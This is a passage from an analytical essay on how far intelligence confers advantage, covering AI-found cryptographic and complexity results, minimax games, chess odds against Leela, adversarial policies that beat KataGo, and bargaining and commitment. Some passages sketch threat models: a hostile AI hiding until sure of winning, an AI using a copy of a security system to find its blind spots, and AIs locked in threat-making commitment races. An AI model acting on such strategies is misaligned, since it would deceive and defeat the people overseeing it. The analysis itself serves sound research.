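The signature scheme HAWK shows how weak that evidence can be. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for instance, would cut an attacker's work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about \$100,000.

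Further weaknesses may follow. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that several AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography already in use. The agencies said that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

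### Limits of a problem and limits of knowledge

Other results from 2026 show how difficult it is to tell whether a problem is inherently hard or people just haven't found the best method. The clearest case is multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, which takes about *n*³ steps by the method students learn. By August 2026 the best known exponent was about 2.371, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls thinking that 2.25 might be the limit, but says it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. In November OpenAI proved that any method that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides needs at least *n*<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications and divisions.

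For tables with 10,000 rows, the three exponents give a trillion, three billion and one billion steps, ignoring constant factors. Until October, mathematicians had not reached the limit of what methods of this kind can do, and they now know what that limit is. A method that works directly on the computer's bits might still be faster than that limit allows.

The proof that *VP* differs from *VNP* has a similar restriction. VP and VNP are versions of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, and the test case is two formulas for a table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms, and the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates a determinant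 of 0 and a permanent of 450 for a table of the numbers 1 to 9.

The minus signs in the determinant let many terms cancel, so a computer can calculate it quickly even for a large table. In November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, this does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual bits of a number. The best known method takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), while the number proved necessary grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

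In linear programming, the apparent limit turned out to be a gap in knowledge. Researchers already had polynomial-time algorithms, but the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. They had long wanted a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, in which the number of operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released one on November 24.

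AI also overturned a limit that many researchers had believed in. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, each with three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the main algorithm without human input. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published a simpler, 18-page proof with help from ChatGPT.

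In OpenAI's algorithm, the number of steps is roughly

$$2^{\,C\,n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

for some constant *C*. The fraction log log *n*/√log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large.

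The refutation also gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that the known methods for many other problems were close to the best possible. Those arguments no longer hold, although their conclusions may still be true.

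Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that they differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm and nobody has a good approach. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that people proved Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. Recent results partly support both views. In 2022 Fortnow thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself. But the 372 open problems whose solutions OpenAI released in October were less than 10% of those it had tried, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the solutions brought an answer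 to P versus NP any closer.

### Inferring failure from hardness

Three conditions must hold before a hardness theorem implies that an agent will fail. The agent must be unable to succeed without solving the problem in the theorem, the cases it faces must be hard and large enough for the theorem to matter, and an approximate answer must be useless. A company planning its deliveries rarely meets any of these conditions. A spy who has only a well-encrypted message may meet all three if the code is as strong as experts think, partly because a nearly correct key reveals nothing.

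Even then, the conclusion covers only one way of reading the message. The spy could instead steal the key, bribe someone who has it, or find a mistake in the software. Paoletto cites IBM for the claim that most data breaches come from human error.

Hardness can also help the less intelligent side. People can check a machine's solution to a problem in NP even if they could never have found it themselves. Similarly, in the computer-checked proofs of 2026, a short program verifies each step. People can then rely on the conclusion without trusting the AI that found the proof, as long as they check that the proof is of the right statement.

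## Games of pure conflict and what a weaker player can guarantee

In some games, people can hold their own against opponents they could never outthink, just as they can check proofs they could never have found. The clearest cases are two-player games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most disputes between people or countries also involve shared interests, which change the analysis.

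### The minimax theorem

Someone who always chooses rock at rock-paper-scissors will lose every round to an opponent who notices. But someone who rolls a die, and plays rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4 and scissors on a 5 or 6, breaks even on average against anyone if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This is because a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely whatever the opponent chooses. Even a superintelligent opponent who knows exactly how the player uses the die gains no advantage, because neither the intelligence nor the knowledge helps to predict the next roll. After 100 rounds, luck will probably have put one player ahead, but rarely by more than 16 wins.

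In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a safe strategy like this exists in every two-player game of pure conflict with a finite number of options:

$$\max_p\min_q U(p,q)=\min_q\max_p U(p,q)=v$$

*p* is the first player's strategy, meaning the probability of each choice, *q* is the second player's, and *U* is the first player's average winnings. On the left, the first player picks the strategy with the best worst case. In the middle, the second player picks the strategy that most limits what the first can win. By the theorem, both calculations give the same number, *v*, called the game's *minimax value*. The first player can guarantee an average of at least *v* against any opponent, and a perfect opponent can keep the average from going any higher.

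The safe strategy isn't always obvious. If a win with rock moves 2 points from the loser to the winner instead of 1, the safe strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who kept choosing all three equally often would lose an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always played rock.

The player with the die breaks even against a genius but does no better against a fool who plays rock every time. To come out ahead, a player has to guess what the opponent will do and abandon the safe mixture, which gives a clever opponent something to exploit. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to introduce the odd moves of a chess program that takes this risk.

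### Games small enough to solve

In tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, the players take turns and can see everything, so a safe strategy doesn't need random moves. In principle, anyone can find one by working backwards. Every finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. A position one move from the end is worth the best result the player to move can reach, and the same reasoning gives the value of each earlier position, back to the start.

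Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 possible positions, and a child can avoid losing by following a few rules. The child completes a line if possible, blocks the opponent's line if necessary, and watches for moves that threaten two lines at once. If the opponent opens in a corner, the child must reply in the center. If the opponent then takes the opposite corner, the child must play on an edge, because either of the other corners loses.

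Computers have solved larger games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), Kharma and Schintke solved Go on a 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes. The best earlier program had taken more than five hours. Their results cover boards with up to 30 points, but a standard board has 361.

They also found that a guarantee can depend on a small detail of the rules. Under one rule about repeated positions, Black can win all 28 points of a 4-by-7 board. Under a stricter rule that forbids recreating any earlier position, Black can win by only 12 points, and a player who followed the published best line would make a mistake at a move they identify.

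So the weaker player must know the rules, have a safe strategy and carry it out without mistakes. Intelligence is unnecessary if someone else has already worked out the strategy. Computers have stored perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, so a child who could look up the moves would never lose a drawn endgame of that size, whoever the opponent was. But nobody knows the safe strategy for a full board, and a player with extra pieces may lose a position that perfect play would win.

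### A queen against Stockfish

Chess players have long evened out games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, a practice called giving *odds*. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger titotal used it in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to test how much extra material makes up for a huge gap in skill. titotal, whose rating was about 1,100, played Stockfish 14, a program rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The gap between their ratings implies that titotal had a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game.

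When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won about 20 games before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one.

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so the player with the extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. After the bishops and knights have gone, the score is 27 against 18, and the advantage has grown from 30% to 50%. Exchanges also leave fewer pieces to set traps with, which brings the game closer to a size that a weak player can manage. The rook helped less than its 5 points suggest, because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

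Extra material is worth more to a better chess player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who values a knight at around 1,000 rating points for an international master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 for a typical eight-year-old, since weak players soon lose pieces by accident.

### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor test of what superior skill can do with fewer pieces. Like most chess programs, it looks for the move that leads to the best result against the best replies. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses against those replies, so this method gives it little basis for choosing the moves that people find hard to answer.

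A program might have to choose between a quiet move that wins one game in ten and a trap that wins unless its human opponent finds the only correct reply. If people miss that reply 40% of the time, the trap is four times as likely to win. A program that assumes its opponent will find the reply will still choose the quiet move.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured this effect with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent, and Joshi varied how many positions Leela examined before each move.

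| Positions examined per move | Wins with the standard search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, searching further ahead eventually made Leela play worse, because it found the refutations of its own best traps and assumed that the opponent would find them too. Joshi's search examines Leela's own moves as deeply as before, but after a set number of positions, it stops updating its estimate of the opponent's replies and instead samples them in fixed proportions, including some bad ones. With this change, each increase in search improved Leela's play.

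Leela's developers also train special networks for odds games. A comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that these networks train against others that imitate human play. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the main purpose of the program's odds settings seemed to be to allow reasonable opening play and avoid forced exchanges. Avoiding exchanges directly counters titotal's method, since it keeps the game too large for the weaker player to manage.

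### How much Leela can give away

The strictest test took place in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players competed for prize money, with precautions against cheating. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. In most games it started without a rook.

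The table includes these games and several blitz matches. *Blitz* games last only a few minutes per player.

| Leela gives | Human opponents | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
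| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Lost 14–20 |

Nakamura is one of the world's best blitz players. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose. Nakamura had earlier drawn a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

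In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. The five who beat it simplified into winning endgames.

People did much better against Leela when they had more time to think. At rook odds, Leela's results matched those of a player rated about 2,900 in blitz, but only about 2,320 in slow games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the usual gap between these speeds in human play is about 500 points, so the gap of almost 600 suggests that thinking time matters even more at odds. The project also estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 would break even with an extra knight. In blitz, a player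 must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with an extra queen. In 2023, an extra queen was more than enough for titotal, who was rated about 1,100, but those games were against Stockfish and were not blitz.

Early in 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered \$300 to the first titled player to win more than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the player without a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organizers allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, won the prize, and he lost more than he won on his first day. He said that practice against the queen-odds bots had helped. Draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually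 accept a repetition when it was far behind, but beating it took more than 70 moves on average. In March the project announced a second challenge, in which Leela starts without its two knights, and predicted that only a player of about Xiong's strength would win.

Results from casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to harder odds, while people who keep losing stay interested. It also suggests that many players copy Leela's fast pace when they could take longer. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because they had a fixed schedule and prizes, although many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

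Leela can also lose to a near-beginner if the odds are large enough. In a comment on the same post, someone who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess reports beating Leela when it had no bishops or knights. It took the player nine attempts and about 40 minutes in all. By the endgame, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

### Odd strategies that beat Go programs

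A program can play far better than any person on average and still be far from guaranteeing a win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but none after the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early.

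A second attacker exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

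Yet the attacker is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by *exploitability*, which is how far above the game's minimax value the best possible opponent could score against a player. The rock-paper-scissors player with the die has an exploitability of zero. Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, but the attacks show that it is large.

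One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, the researcher then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Knowing one weakness was enough to overcome a large disadvantage in both skill and stones.

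KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each. The second defense was to train KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. The third was to train a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

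| Defense | Positions examined per move | New attackers' wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks again used rings of stones, with variations that people handle easily. In one attack without a ring, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because the rules forbade repeating an earlier position.

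The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Training that attacker still took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any single known attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest training methods that aim more directly at the safe strategy, as some successful poker programs do. The newest network they tested is from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

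### Chess as evidence about open-ended conflict

titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles argued that the details of the fight don't matter, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal objected that the same argument would make Stockfish the favorite without its queen. There will always be some disadvantage in resources, titotal concluded, that no intelligence can overcome.

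Leela's results are consistent with that conclusion, but they show how easily people can underestimate the disadvantage needed. In a test against Stockfish, a queen looked like a comfortable margin for a weak amateur, but a program built for playing at a disadvantage needed much less material. A test of how large an advantage is safe therefore needs an opponent that has prepared for exactly that situation.

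Open-ended conflict differs from chess in ways that could further help the more intelligent side. titotal mentions secret information, a wider range of strategies, new technology and betrayal. Chess players also take turns, whereas a faster agent in a real conflict could act many times before its opponent responded. The gap between Leela's results in blitz and slow games gives some idea of how much speed might matter. One of titotal's readers adds that a hostile AI would hide until it was sure of winning, so people might not get to use their advantage while it was largest.

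Other differences could help the weaker side. Leela knew the rules exactly and could practice as often as its developers liked, but an agent in an unprecedented conflict would have less chance to learn from failed attempts. Leela's opponents also had to play alone. Someone with an extra queen and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela every time. titotal similarly suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a more intelligent one they can't.

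The Go results also suggest that the weaker side can sometimes win, since a poor player beat a superhuman one by finding a blind spot. But the attacker had a copy of its opponent to practice on, and the opponent did not learn from its defeats. People might have the first of these advantages over an AI if its developers keep a copy for testing. An AI with a copy of a security system could use the same approach against it, without needing to be better than the system at anything else.

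## When being better informed makes a player worse off

Extra knowledge can't lower the expected utility of Good's lone reasoner, because nothing in that reasoner's world reacts to what the reasoner knows. But other people do react, and in games that mix conflict with shared interests, their reaction can harm a player more than the knowledge helps.

### Foresight in a game of Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, speed toward each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

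| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the stable outcomes, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If nothing settles who gives way, both may choose at random. When A swerves with probability *p*, B averages 3*p* + (1 − *p*) by swerving and 4*p* by going straight, and these are equal when *p* is 1/2. So if both drivers swerve half the time, neither can do better by changing. Each then averages 2, and they crash in one game out of four.

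Now suppose B can foresee A's move, and A knows this. A goes straight, knowing that B will swerve to get 1 rather than 0. A gets 4 and B gets 1, which is half as much as before, even though B predicts perfectly and responds correctly. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) discusses this kind of result, which the political scientist Steven Brams named the "paradox of omniscience".

A little foresight would have helped B. Suppose B sees A's move in time in only some games, and A knows how often this happens but not when. The table assumes that the drivers keep choosing at random as long as doing so remains stable.

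| Chance that B sees A's move | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 |
| B's average payoff | 2 | 2.05 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |

The switch comes when B sees A's move in 25% of games. Even if B always went straight when it couldn't see, A would get 4 by going straight whenever B saw the move and swerved. Above 25%, A's average payoff from going straight is therefore more than the 1 it would get by swerving. If B sometimes swerved without seeing, going straight would be even better for A. So A always goes straight, and B has to swerve whether or not it sees A's move. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) found a similar threshold in a different game. Small amounts of information about the opponent's move helped the player who bought it, but beyond a certain point the opponent switched to a safer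 strategy and the buyer did worse.

How much foresight hurts B in Chicken depends on what would have happened without it. If B was going to give way anyway, B loses nothing. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes an example from economics without this ambiguity. Two companies make the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second company can see the first one's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units. The second company's best reply is to make 3, which lowers the price to 3. The first company then earns 18 and the second only 9.

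The second company would like to ignore what it has seen and make 4 units as before. But that would earn it only 8, so the first company has no reason to expect it to do so.

Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that in almost every game, some small change would give a player more information and a lower expected payoff. The theorem allows any change that increases the amount of information, including one that replaces useful facts with a larger number of useless ones, so it doesn't show that information usually hurts.

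### The Hirshleifer effect

Information can also do harm by arriving before people have had time to trade, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Suppose one of two neighboring farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, with equal odds for each. Each farmer's utility is the square root of income, so going from 0 to 50 matters more than going from 50 to 100. If they agree to split the harvest before learning who will get it, each is sure of 50, which gives a utility of about 7.1. If they learn who will get it before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the news is only 5.

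If the two farmers agree in advance to share the total harvest of 100, each is sure of 50, which has a utility of about 7.1. But if both learn from a perfect forecast who will be lucky before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0. The expected utility is 5, the same as from a certain income of 25, so each would give up as much as half of the insured 50 to prevent the forecast.

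Hirshleifer notes that the forecast does no such harm if it comes after people have traded. It can also do good if it helps them produce more. If the forecast gave the unlucky farmer time to plant a different crop, and that crop yielded more than about 17, both farmers would have a higher expected utility with the forecast than with the insurance.

A farmer who secretly learned the outcome would agree to share only when their own crop was going to fail. Their expected utility would be about 8.5, while the unsuspecting neighbor's would fall to about 3.5. But a neighbor who knew about the forecast would take any offer to share as a sign that the other farmer's crop would fail, and would refuse. Both farmers would then be back to an expected utility of 5.

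### The strength of binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) denies that being more intelligent, richer or better at debating is always an advantage in a negotiation. It argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In one of Thomas Schelling's examples, a buyer thinks a house is worth \$20,000 but wants to pay \$16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so a refusal to go higher isn't convincing. The buyer therefore makes a legally binding bet with a third party that loses the buyer \$5,000 if the house sells to them for more than \$16,000. Paying \$19,000 would now cost the buyer \$24,000 in all, so the seller can only accept \$16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

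A driver in Chicken can commit to not swerving by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but this works only if the other driver sees it. Schelling points out in *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable may have an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't arrive in time to change their mind. He gives the secret ballot as another example of useful weakness. Voters who can't prove how they voted are safer from intimidation, since nobody can tell whether a threat worked.

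Binding oneself is also risky. If two people bargain by letter and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives, they may commit to incompatible prices and lose a sale that both wanted.

These examples don't show that stupid negotiators generally win. Thinking of the bet took some ingenuity, and a more intelligent buyer is more likely to find such a device. But a flexible, reasonable person who has no way to commit can lose to someone who is simply stubborn. Schelling notes that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as someone who really is.

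### Parfit's robber

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which a man does best by making himself temporarily insane. A robber breaks into the house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that the threat is serious.

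The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to write down the car's license plate number, so the robber's best option is to leave.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The philosopher David Gauthier disagrees that the resulting actions are irrational. On his view, an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that the person benefits from having, so the drugged man is acting rationally.

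Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) replies with a case of two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other learns to ignore all threats, which should leave the first person no reason to make any. But in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but that it isn't rational to ignore this one and die for a coconut.

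Which of them is right about the word matters little for a player's prospects. In both of Parfit's cases, someone who visibly responds to threats is easier to exploit, and someone who can't respond to them is in danger if the other side makes a mistake. The man with the safe also had to be thinking clearly to take the drug, so his case counts against staying visibly rational throughout the robbery, but not against being intelligent when it began.

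### Commitment races

If the first player to make a commitment wins, players have a reason to commit before thinking much. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could lead highly capable AI systems into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat.

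In these races, who goes first depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. Suppose an agent thinks about its rival long enough to work out that the rival has already committed to going straight. Its best choice is now to swerve. If it had committed to going straight before working this out, the rival might have swerved instead. Both agents would benefit from learning more before either commits, but each has a reason to go first, so they may commit while they still understand the situation poorly.

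In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they have slightly different ideas of fairness. Suppose they have 100 acres to divide, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 acres each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 acres and B about 33, two thirds of the maximum for each.

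Either rule would be much better for both than a war. But if A has committed to fight for 67 acres and B to fight for 50, their demands add up to 117, and they fight.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is the most likely outcome. He accepts that people seldom end up in such fights, but he thinks AIs could make more extreme commitments because they could alter their own code. An agent also has a reason to delay, since a commitment made in ignorance may turn out to be bad. Nobody has shown whether the motive to commit early or the motive to delay would be stronger in a real AI.

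Each side could soften its commitment by refusing an unfair demand only some of the time. If a fight would leave A with nothing and B accepts A's demand for 67 acres 75% of the time, A gets 50 acres on average, no more than if it had asked for 50, and they fight in only a quarter of cases. If B accepts slightly less often, A does worse by demanding 67 than by asking for 50, which would discourage an A that was still deciding what to demand. If A had already bound itself to demand 67, B would lose land by refusing and wouldn't change A's behavior.

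*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents avoid simulating one another until they have made their own commitments. The author has since reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now thinks the proposal might only keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

### Secrecy and its limits

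In Chicken, B's foresight hurts B only because A knows about it. If B could secretly foresee A's moves, A would still swerve half the time. B would get 4 when A swerved and 1 when A went straight, an average of 2.5. That is more than the 2 B gets without foresight and the 1 B gets when A knows about the foresight.

Abraham Neyman generalized this argument in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991). Examples in which information hurts a player compare two different games. In Chicken, B has foresight in only one of the games, and in that game A also knows that B has it. Neyman argued that a proper test must place both situations inside one larger game in which only one player's information improves. He proved that this player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

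The theorem explains where the harm comes from, but it doesn't help a player who can't hide that it is better informed. In Chicken, A goes straight if A thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B can foresee the move. Even a false reputation for foresight can therefore hurt B. If B can't foresee anything but A mistakenly thinks it probably can, A will still go straight, and B will do best to swerve and get a payoff of 1. An agent famous for its intelligence could find it hard to lose such a reputation.

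Secrecy also doesn't help the two farmers if both see the forecast. Once the lucky farmer knows they will be lucky, they won't agree to share, whatever the other one knows. The farmers can protect themselves only by agreeing to share before the forecast arrives. If they can't, knowing more leaves them both worse off on average.

### Ignoring information and committing first

A capable agent can do anything a less capable one can, including refusing to look. If B shuts its eyes and A sees this, the game is the same as it was before B had foresight. B can do better still by throwing out its steering wheel first, which gets it 4 if A gives way. Intelligence may help an agent notice in time that it needs to do this and find a commitment that others will believe.

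A promise to ignore information isn't enough, because once A has visibly gone straight, keeping the promise would leave B with 0 instead of 1, and A can work that out. The producer that sees its rival's output has the same problem. Foresight therefore still hurts an agent that can't hide it or verifiably give it up, unless the agent can commit before its rivals do. When both sides can commit, they may end up in a commitment race, and even intelligent players can crash if neither learns of the other's commitment in time.

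### Pure conflict and fully shared interests

In a two-player game of pure conflict, being known to have foresight doesn't hurt a player. A player with extra information can still play the safe strategy whose guarantee von Neumann proved, and that guarantee holds however the opponent reacts to the information. At rock-paper-scissors, a player known to foresee the opponent's choices wins every round. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* proves more generally that each player in such games gains from knowing more. Throwing out the steering wheel works in Chicken because both drivers want to avoid a crash, but in pure conflict no outcome is bad for both players, so neither can make that kind of threat.

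Being better informed also does no harm in some games where the players' interests coincide. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which everyone benefits when the players know more. For example, two friends trying to meet in a city are both better off if either learns where the other is going. Chicken lies between these extremes, as do most negotiations, in which the two sides disagree about the terms but both prefer a deal to a fight.

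## What else success depends on

An agent with no opponents can still gain little from greater intelligence if it has to wait for an experiment, a machine or a signature.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve or that it needs in order to be useful.

The *speed of the outside world* sets a minimum time for many projects. Cells take time to grow, and human trials often take years. The delays add up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If developing a treatment requires ten three-month experiments in sequence, it will take at least two and a half years, even if the researcher needs no time to think. A more intelligent researcher might need only six experiments, but those would still take a year and a half.

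*Need for data* holds back the particle physicists. *Intrinsic complexity* includes chaotic systems, where Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict only slightly further ahead than people can. *Constraints from humans* include laws, habits and the behavior of governments, which he thinks have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. *Physical laws* are the strictest limit. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable.

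Intelligence can get around some of these factors in time, but never physical laws. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. They might also help simplify clinical trials.

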